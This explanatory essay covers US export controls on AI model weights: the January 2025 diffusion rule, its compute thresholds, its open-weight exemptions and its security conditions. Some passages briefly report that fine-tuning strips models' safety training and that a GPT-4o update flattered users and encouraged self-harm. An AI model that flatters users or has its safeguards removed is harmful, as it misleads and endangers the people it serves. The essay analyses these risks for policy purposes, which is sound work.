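# Export controls on AI model weights: can law keep frontier models closed?

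## What are model weights, and what does it mean to withhold them?

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending a trained AI model out of a country or giving it to foreigners inside that country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses, issued the first such control in January 2025. The government withdrew it in May, before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the department used export law to cut off foreign access to two models that people use over the internet, and in October 2026 China published a draft control. Before these measures, governments had largely let companies decide whether to keep the most capable models closed.

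An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots has an architecture, which is a design for a long series of mathematical operations, and weights, which are numbers that set how heavily the result of each operation counts. Engineers write the architecture as computer code, while the weights come from training. A training procedure feeds the program large quantities of data, scores its outputs and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule, opens with much the same description and explains that the weights matter most because rivals can often look up or reconstruct an architecture and its supporting code with far less effort than it takes to train new weights.

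Developers measure that effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The 2025 rule set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand of them working together would need about 116 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security used compute as a stand-in for ability because a model of a given architecture tends to improve with more of it, but acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

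Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. They are data files that ordinary equipment can store and send, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

### Holding the weights and using a hosted model

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed-weight if the developer has not published them. The public gets, at most, hosted access to a closed-weight model, which means using it over the internet through an app or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. Withholding weights means keeping them from the public, whether the developer chooses to or a law requires it.

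*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access that begins with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are Midjourney's image generator, which people can use only through the company's own interface, and Anthropic's Claude 4, which can also receive requests from other software. Customers can also fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, without receiving the weights. At the open end of the scale are Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

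The difference matters for misuse because customers don't run a hosted model on their own machines, so the developer can check who they are, screen their requests and the model's answers, and close accounts that break the terms of use. The developer can also fix a fault for every user by correcting one copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download more than three million times a month. OpenAI can't take that release back. It could issue a corrected version, but, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*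 (2026) points out, a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does little about anyone who has already saved the file.

Whoever holds the weights can also change the model. Filters around it are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is only slightly harder to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can remove such safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable these safeguards.

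One kind of safeguard stays with the weights when they are copied. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has markedly reduced what models know about biological threats in some experiments, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how much filtering can help when the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer systems. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it laborious.

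*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting open weights. Its main evidence is that in 2024 researchers broke the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model using the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten malicious examples and for less than $0.20. Users may therefore still be able to remove a model's safety training when its weights are withheld, if the developer sells fine-tuning. But the developer can inspect the examples that customers upload, turn a customer away or shut the service down, and it can do none of this once it has published the weights. The finding shows that withholding weights is not enough for safety, but it doesn't show that withholding them makes no difference.

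### Why hosted safeguards depend on closed weights

Safeguards on hosted models keep a dangerous ability scarce only while no equally capable model's weights are public. For example, a hosted model might be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, while its developer's filters stop nearly every such request. If another developer, in any country, publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at biology, the first model's filters still work, but anyone prepared to download the second model and strip out its refusals can get the same help.

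In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted closed models weaker than the best open model from its export controls, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal such a model while a better one was free to download. A company also can't keep a capability scarce just by withholding its own weights, since a single other developer can make it available to everyone by publishing comparable ones.

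*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the closed frontier, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months. Such figures usually come from general tests (one well-known index combines 39 benchmarks into a single score), so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be wider or narrower.

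The difference in risk between hosted and open models is a matter of degree. Attackers still get past the safeguards of hosted models at a high rate, Bengio and colleagues report, and many people who download an open model lack the skill or motive to remove its protections. A release can therefore be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that measure, the second open model with a given ability adds much less danger than the first. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

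Theft is the other way for weights to get out. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case, though Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief who keeps the file private gains the model's abilities, but those abilities stay scarce unless the thief posts the file, which has the same effect as publishing the weights.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine a model directly, small firms can adapt it to languages and trades that large developers neglect, and hospitals or lawyers can run it without sending confidential records to another company's server. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. The case for withholding weights concerns the most capable models, and it is strongest before anyone has published the weights of an equally capable one.

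### Why a developer keeps weights closed

Developers withhold weights largely for commercial reasons. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a company that gives away the weights lets competitors sell the same product. A developer may also decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous. OpenAI seems to have weighed this danger with gpt-oss. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reported that versions of the model deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability, and such a test is useful only if a bad result could count against release. Finally, a government may compel the developer to keep the weights closed.

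These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that profits from secrecy has a strong incentive to describe it as caution. Commercial secrecy lasts only while it is profitable, and a voluntary safety decision lasts until the company changes its mind. A legal requirement can outlast both, but it binds only the people and acts that the law covers. An export control covers fewer acts than one might expect because of how it defines its terms.

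### The vocabulary of US export law

Suppose a company in California has trained a closed model and wants to copy the weights file to a server in Ireland to serve its European customers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) provides the legal authority to control that copying, and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The company must first ask whether the file is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, and items of US origin remain so wherever they go. BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over the file after it arrives in Ireland. Some foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR, for instance those made with controlled US equipment (the "foreign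 direct product rule"). Jurisdiction does not by itself mean that the company needs a licence.

An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Uploading the file to a server in Ireland is an export even if the company owns the server. Sending it from Ireland to Singapore would be a reexport, and passing it to a different user within Ireland would be an in-country transfer.

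BIS does not treat sending or storing an unclassified file abroad as an export if the company protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This works for a backup copy but not for a working server, which must decrypt the weights to answer anyone. Decryption that releases controlled technology needs the same permission as an export. Knowingly handing over the decryption key also needs that permission if it would lead to an unauthorised release.

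The file can also count as exported without leaving California. A "release" occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India on a temporary work visa opens the file in the San Francisco office, the law treats that as an export to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

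The deemed-export provision covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, so whether it covers weights depends on how they are classified. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item, and software as a collection of programs. Weights fit neither definition perfectly because they are numbers that nobody wrote and that do nothing without an architecture. BIS classed them as technology in 2025, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, concludes more tentatively that access to the weights is "probably a technology release". There is a separate dispute over whether a foreigner who only sends questions to a hosted model also receives a release.

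Next the company looks for its item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how to read the number. BIS created 4E091 for advanced closed weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, while the remaining digits indicate the type of control and distinguish the entry from nearby entries. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99, and it needs no licence for most destinations.

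For a listed item, the entry and the destination together determine whether the company needs a licence from BIS. A licence exception authorises the export in advance if the exporter meets stated conditions. If no exception fits, the company applies, and BIS decides under a published review policy. The policy may presume approval or denial, though either presumption can be overcome, or it may call for case-by-case review. BIS can change the policy, and with it the chance of getting a licence, without changing the list entry. In January 2026, it moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still needed a licence, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026).

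All of these steps apply only while the file is subject to the EAR, and the company can end that by publishing it. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes being posted on a website open to the public. The company might need a licence to place a single guarded copy in Ireland, but if it posted the same weights for anyone to download, the EAR would no longer give BIS any control over them. BIS has written exceptions to this exclusion for certain encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, but as of August 2026 it had written none for model weights.

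## What did the January 2025 rule require of a developer?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, required a developer to get a licence before sending the weights of a very large closed model to any other country, unless it met the conditions of a single exception. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its main security standards. BIS reversed course in May (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*), so no developer ever had to meet the requirements described below.

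### What BIS wanted from the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mainly worried about theft and diversion (an item reaching someone the exporter had no permission to supply). US intelligence agencies had assessed that AI models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. BIS reasoned that every copy of a frontier model abroad gave someone another chance to take it, even in an allied country with good export controls. It worried more about weights than chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in an instant. A terrorist group that obtained them might have the model's full abilities permanently.

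BIS wanted to let model weights leave the country, but only for secure facilities in trusted hands. It thought that US developers might need servers abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that the world would get the full benefit of AI only if trusted foreign organisations could work with it. The 2018 Act behind the regulations also told BIS to protect US technological leadership. BIS hoped that slowing the spread of each new generation of weights would give officials and developers time to study the risks and work on safeguards first.

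### The terms of ECCN 4E091

The control was a single new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, which covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with "10^26 or more" operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "more than" 10^26 in parts of the preamble, but the entry is the binding text. Notes to the entry excluded published weights, lightly modified versions of them, and closed models weaker than the best open one.

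BIS's legal grounds for the control were regional stability, which applied to every destination, and anti-terrorism, which applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

"Parameters" meant any value that a model learns during training, mainly its weights and its biases, which are numbers that the model adds to its intermediate results. The entry did not cover the architecture or the supporting code.

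The rule counted as "operations" the calculations done in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. It did not count gathering and cleaning the data. It also did not count running the finished model, except in some cases where the model produced training data for another.

BIS included a worked example of how to count training operations. A network layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs has N = I × O weights. For each item of training data, computing the layer's output takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as many, or 4N. Each item therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D items takes 6ND. The same arithmetic gives a rough count for a whole language model. A model with one trillion weights that uses all of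 them for every token (a word fragment) reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and 3 × 10^26 after 50 trillion.

A technical note from the Bureau of Industry and Security prevented developers from getting under the threshold simply by having a large model teach a small one. If more than ten per cent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

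Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on text generated by its own private model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The note adds the private model's operations to the small model's total, which comes to more than 3.2 × 10^26. The small model's weights therefore need a licence, even though its own training fell well below the threshold. Without the note, the company could have transferred much of the large model's ability to uncontrolled weights. Outsiders can also try this technique, called distillation, on a hosted model by collecting its answers. They would have struggled to do the count, because they would have needed the original developer's training figures.

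### Where the threshold came from

President Biden had already used 10^26 as a threshold in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models, including who owned and held the weights, how the companies protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the department set a technical definition, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, again with 10^26 as the interim threshold.

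The number therefore began as a stopgap for deciding who had to file reports. BIS used it to decide which models needed a licence, and dropped the order's lower threshold for biology models. A developer that trained a model on gene sequences with 10^24 operations would have had to report it under the order, but the export control would not have covered the model. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

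The Bureau of Industry and Security set its threshold in compute because research showed that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights, the amount of training data and the compute used in training. Experts disagreed about whether more weights or more data improved performance most, but they generally agreed that more compute did. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so a company could tell in advance whether its model would exceed the threshold.

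BIS thought a lower threshold would be futile because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had models of their own. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The law firm WilmerHale, in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), understood BIS to believe that no existing model had yet reached the threshold.

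Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. BIS relied on a relationship between compute and ability that holds for a fixed architecture, and it observed that developers of closed models had found private methods of getting more ability from the same compute. Two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in what they can do, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model that falls below the rule's compute threshold.

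The government has since turned to measuring ability directly. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, calls for a classified process that tests a model's cyber skills to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. For the skills they cover, at least, such tests are more relevant than a count of training operations. But nobody can run them until the model exists, whereas a company can estimate the number of operations before training begins.

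### Getting a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send 4E091 weights anywhere in the world, including to allies. A developer's chance of getting one depended on a list of the United States and 18 other destinations: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served US and allied interests. Poland, India, Singapore and Brazil were not on the list.

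BIS did not describe its review policy consistently. In one part of the preamble, it said it would presume denial for every application, because a single diversion could be disastrous and would be hard to contain. In another, it said it would presume approval for listed destinations and denial for all others. The regulation, § 742.6(b)(14), contains only a presumption of denial, which applies to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is outside the listed destinations.

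ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's note, combines these readings by treating approval as the default both for listed countries and for companies based in them. Under any of these readings, a company from an unlisted country could expect a refusal unless it gave BIS a reason to depart from the presumption of denial.

### The exception and its security conditions

A developer would usually have wanted to avoid applying for a licence, and the only exception available for 4E091 weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It allowed the developer to send weights, without asking BIS, to any organisation whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a listed destination, including the developer's own foreign offices. The recipient could store the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, but the facility had to meet three sets of standards.

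The Bureau of Industry and Security took these standards from its guidelines for validated end users, a programme that let approved data-centre operators receive AI chips without a licence for each shipment. A facility that stored weights had to meet the standards whether or not it belonged to the programme. The standards are paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the regulations.

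Paragraph 14 covered the building and its computers. The operator had to meet the requirements for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site also needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.

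Paragraph 15 required the operator to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. For every connection through which someone might reach the weights, the operator had to work out the data rate needed for its legitimate purpose and cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. A cap slows a thief because the file is so large. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and copying them in six months would require a steady rate of about 127 kilobytes a second.

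Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data centre. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a country under an arms embargo could not have unescorted access, and those who had worked for companies from these places needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what they had access to.

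Developers had until January 2026 to meet these standards, so for the eight months after May 2025 they could have used the exception before their facilities complied. WilmerHale described the storage conditions as applying to weights held outside the listed countries. But § 740.27, the text of the exception, applies them to all the weights it authorises, which would include those in a data centre in Ireland, a listed country.

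The exception involved little contact with BIS. The developer only had to keep records. The recipient of the weights did not have to sign a certificate, unlike a buyer of AI chips, whose certificate went to BIS if the order was large.

Access to the weights by foreign staff, such as the Indian engineer in San Francisco, would be a deemed export, but BIS waived the licence for "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in listed destinations, whatever their nationality. A contractor or a visiting academic might therefore still have needed a licence. BIS defined "permanent regular employees" by reference to another part of its regulations, though in the preamble it wrote more loosely of anyone such an organisation employs.

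### Following one model abroad

Suppose a California company has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no published model is as capable. The model's weights fall under export classification 4E091.

The company first copies the weights to its own servers in Ireland. This is an export, but the exception applies because the company has its headquarters in the United States and Ireland is not under an arms embargo. From January 2026 the Irish data centre must meet the security standards. If it can't, the company can apply for a licence, which it would probably get under the policy in the preamble.

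Next, the company copies the weights to its own servers in Brazil. The exception still applies, even though Brazil is unlisted, because it depends on where the company has its headquarters. If the Brazilian data centre fails the security standards, the company has to apply for a licence. The application would then face a presumption of denial under the preamble, because Brazil is unlisted, but not under the regulation, because the company is American. The exception would not cover a server in China, however well the company guarded it.

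A Brazilian cloud company now asks for a copy so that it can host the model itself. The exception does not cover the company, and BIS would presume denial of a licence. Hosting the copy in an Irish data centre would not help, because the company would still have its headquarters in Brazil. A German cloud company could receive a copy under the exception and even run it in Brazil, if its data centre there met the standards. The rule could therefore treat two equally secure data centres on the same street in São Paulo differently because of where their owners were based. BIS was assuming that a company's nationality predicts the risk of diversion better than the location of its servers does.

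Under this rule, customers in Brazil can use the model through its API without a licence because the weights stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was imposing "no new restrictions" on such use, and it saw API access as the way for the rest of the world to benefit from frontier models. It did not address whether older parts of export law might apply to a hosted model.

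### Models trained outside the United States

The licence requirement would have achieved much less if developers could train equally capable models overseas and send them wherever they liked. BIS therefore extended its jurisdiction with a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). The rule treated the data centre used for training as a plant, and its chips and servers as major components. If the plant or a major component was subject to the EAR and belonged to certain listed categories, including advanced AI chips, any 4E091 weights it produced were also subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips made directly with US technology.

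Suppose a French company trains a closed model in France with 3 × 10^26 operations on such chips. BIS has jurisdiction over the model's weights even if the company has no American staff, investors or code. Under the exception, the company can move the weights to its own secure servers in Brazil, but it needs a US licence to give a Brazilian company a copy.

A developer from the United Arab Emirates, which is unlisted, would have had less freedom. It could have used its model's weights where it trained them, because that is not an export. But it would have needed a licence to send them to its own servers in Kenya or to give them to another company inside the Emirates, and BIS would have presumed denial in both cases.

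A model under US jurisdiction remained so even after further work on uncontrolled equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified that this applied to fine-tuning and to quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely. The new provision did not cover a developer who trained a model abroad entirely on equipment outside US jurisdiction, so its reach depended on US control of the chip supply.

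The rule also required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere and set quotas for unlisted countries. Keeping weights from a foreign government achieves little if it can train an equally good model itself, which BIS thought would take thousands of these chips. Companies approved to build data centres in unlisted countries could have more chips, but BIS set their allowances to keep them about twelve months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. These companies also needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed destinations.

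### Cloud providers

A foreign company can also train a model on machines it rents inside the United States. When the training ends, the cloud provider hands the weights to the customer, which may be an American subsidiary of the foreign company. The weights have not yet left the country, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent.

In response, BIS added red flag 28 to the warning signs in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. It applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights then went abroad without a licence, the provider would have "aided and abetted" a violation.

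WilmerHale noted that this is a strict liability offence, so a provider can be liable without intending any wrong. ArentFox Schiff thought the guidance might become "a vast expansion" of the EAR, since it covered services supplied within the United States to American subsidiaries. The guidance was still milder than a ban, because a foreign customer could train the model on American machines and needed no export licence if it kept the weights in the United States. Under Executive Order 14110, the government had sought reports on foreign training runs, whereas under red flag 28 the provider was only expected to question its customer.

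### What the rule compelled

A developer that sent controlled weights abroad had to store them securely and be selective about who received them. If it kept them in the United States, it had few obligations to BIS. Storing weights on a US server is not an export, and the rule by itself set no security standard for them, although a thief could do as much harm with that copy as with one stored abroad. The developer would still have needed to check whether foreign contractors could open the file. The rule did not require it to test the model for dangerous abilities or screen how customers used it.

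The rule also did not require anyone to keep a model closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its data-centre guidelines by stating that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The conditions made it harder for others to take weights that a developer had chosen to withhold, but they did not stop the developer from later deciding to publish them. The California company could still have published its weights even after BIS had refused it a licence to supply the Brazilian company.

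## Why did the rule exempt open weights, and what did that do to its reach?

The licence requirement covered only weights that a developer kept private, so a developer could always avoid it by publishing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended this because it judged that open models, as they stood in January 2025, did more good than harm. Two notes to the 4E091 entry also exempted some private weights, and they made the control's reach depend on what the most capable open developer in the world chose to release.

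### The case for leaving open weights alone

BIS said the exemption was consistent with its "general practice" on published material. But it could have tried to write an exception to that practice for frontier weights, as it had for some encryption software, so it also explained why it thought open models did not yet justify one.

The agency that issued the rule knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same compute.

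If BIS was right about the models of the time, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed every known open model even without an exemption. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the rule as an attempt to control model weights, most of which it then exempted, but the exemption made a difference only for models that developers had yet to train.

The benefits BIS had in mind went mostly to people outside the large AI companies. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the models' risks for themselves. Small firms could supply expertise the leading developers lacked. BIS's example was translation software, where small companies had used open weights to build many of the best products. A closed model's abilities were available only to its developer, those who negotiated access, and anyone who stole the weights.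 BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

That conclusion is hard to extend to much stronger models. A translation company can do good work with a model well behind the frontier, but the danger BIS feared, help with weapons and cyberattacks, grows as models become more capable. The risks could therefore outweigh the benefits even if every benefit on BIS's list remained.

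BIS drew on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the report's advice section, compares restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them, and recommends monitoring. It says the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should gather and evaluate evidence, be ready to act on it, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. In the rule, BIS similarly promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models and to consider how to respond if those risks increased, but it did not say what level of risk would change its mind.

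NTIA acknowledged that its report offered little insight into future open models, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after a model with the dangerous ability existed. If that model is open, waiting for the evidence means acting too late to contain it, because nobody can recall published weights.

If the model is closed, the government may still have time to act, because closed models have usually reached a given level of ability before open ones. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills in October 2026. In about that time, officials would have to test the closed model, agree that it was dangerous, and bring a new rule into force. They would also need the legal power to forbid publication.

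### Which private weights were also exempt

Note 2 to the entry exempted closed models that BIS thought were not worth stealing. In the preamble, BIS described these models as "less powerful" than the best open model, but the binding text uses a test based on compute.

Under that test, someone first has to identify the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. They then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. Call this number M. A closed model trained with fewer than M operations is exempt. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are outside the entry anyway, so the working threshold is whichever is larger:

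threshold = max(10^26, M)

A developer could rely on BIS guidance for the value of M, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published one. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify its model.

Note 1 dealt with models built from open ones. A hospital that downloads an open model and trains it further on its own records will probably keep the new weights private, so the ordinary exclusion for published material doesn't cover them. BIS wanted people to be able to adapt open models in this way. It therefore exempted the new weights as long as the additional training stayed within an allowance:

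allowance = max(2.5 × 10^25, M/4)

The preamble gives the fixed part of the allowance for further training as 2 × 10^25, but the entry on the Commerce Control List gives 2.5 × 10^25, the figure ArentFox Schiff used in its summary. With the preamble's figure, the percentage takes over once M passes 8 × 10^25, because a quarter of M then exceeds the fixed amount. With the entry's figure, it takes over at 10^26, where M also begins to raise the threshold for closed models. The entry's figure therefore keeps the allowance at a quarter of the threshold in force, which suggests that the preamble's figure was a mistake.

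| Operations needed to match the best open model (M) | Working threshold for a closed model | Further training of an open model exempt up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

Suppose that matching the best open model would take 2 × 10^26 operations, as in the third row, and that a California company has trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26. That is well over the threshold in the entry's heading, but 4E091 does not apply, so the company can give a copy to the Brazilian cloud provider without the licence it would otherwise have needed. If the company had used 3 × 10^26 operations, 4E091 would cover the weights.

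A second company downloads the best open model, which its developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and trains it privately with another 4 × 10^25. The total is 2.4 × 10^26, above the working threshold, but the new weights are exempt because the added training is within the allowance of 5 × 10^25. Had the company added 6 × 10^25, it would have lost the exemption. A third company that trained a closed model from scratch with the same 2.4 × 10^26 operations would need a licence to send it to Brazil.

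BIS called the exempt amount of further training, 5 × 10^25 operations, "relatively small". It is small compared with the compute used to train a frontier model, but it is more than the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. With that much compute, a company could change a model substantially, including by training it for a dangerous specialty on data that nobody else has.

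However, Note 1 made no difference for the open models of January 2025. Adding the full 2.5 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B would have brought the total to 6.3 × 10^25, still below the threshold. The note would matter only once someone published a model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

### What a strong open release did to the control

Because publication ended BIS's jurisdiction over a model's weights, the rule could not stop a developer from publishing them. A sufficiently strong release also removed controls on weights that other companies were keeping private. Suppose the best open model would take 10^26 operations to match, and a developer then publishes one that would take 8 × 10^26. Every closed model trained with between 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 operations is released from control that day. The allowance for further training of an open model also rises from 2.5 × 10^25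 to 2 × 10^26 operations, so a company could privately add twice the original threshold without needing a licence under 4E091.

The notes did not require the open model's developer to be American, so a Chinese company could have released American companies from a US export control by publishing a strong enough model, and BIS could not have prevented it.

Publication also weakened the safeguard against distillation, because a developer did not have to count the training of a teacher model whose weights were public. In the earlier example, a private teacher brought a small model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations under the control. With an open teacher, the total would have included only those operations and the ones used to generate the data. The developer could also have kept the teacher private and published the generated data, since the note applied only to unpublished data, but rivals could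 then have trained on it too.

This retreat was sensible for a control meant to prevent the theft of scarce abilities, but BIS could not control how quickly it happened. If open developers stayed close behind the frontier, the control would cover a model only briefly.

### Did the exemption reward publication?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* likens US policy to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are posted online, and notes that several analyses have called the exemption a paradox or a loophole. The comparison fits models that developers have already published, but fits less well for the stronger closed models that BIS wrote the control to cover, because nobody had posted their weights. The essay describes the problem as practically unsolvable, because published weights can't be controlled and US free-speech law may protect publication.

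It criticises the exemption for letting weights through. A separate concern is that the exemption may have encouraged developers to publish their weights, because publishing was the simplest way to avoid the licence requirement. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a developer stood to save.

A leading American developer would have gained little by publishing its weights, because it could already use the exception for its own data centres abroad and serve API customers freely. Publishing would have spared it the security standards and allowed Brazilian or Indian companies to host the model, but it would also have given the model to every competitor. It might even have freed those competitors' own closed models from control under Note 2. BIS observed that developers already held their most advanced closed models closely before any law required it. It is hard to believe that such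 a company would give away its main asset to avoid some paperwork and the cost of more secure buildings.

A developer that earns its money elsewhere, for example by selling chips or advertising, loses less by publishing, so a modest regulatory saving could count for more. Even for these developers, the exemption may have mattered mainly because it let those that already meant to publish carry on.

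The incentive to publish looks strongest for developers outside the listed destinations. The company in the United Arab Emirates could expect BIS to refuse it a licence to move private weights to its own servers in Kenya. Publishing the weights was the only way to use them there without American permission, so the rule would have pushed the company towards publication, which would be the worst outcome for BIS if the model were dangerous.

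The exemption also favoured full publication over careful sharing. A developer that gave its weights to fifty vetted safety researchers around the world, who agreed not to pass them on, would probably not have published them in the legal sense. It might therefore have needed licences for some of those researchers, even though it could have posted the weights publicly without one.

BIS withdrew the rule before anyone had to choose, so how much any of this would have changed developers' behaviour is a matter of judgement. The commercial argument seems persuasive to me for the companies at the frontier in early 2025, but much weaker for foreign developers trying to catch up with them.

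### Which models exceed the threshold

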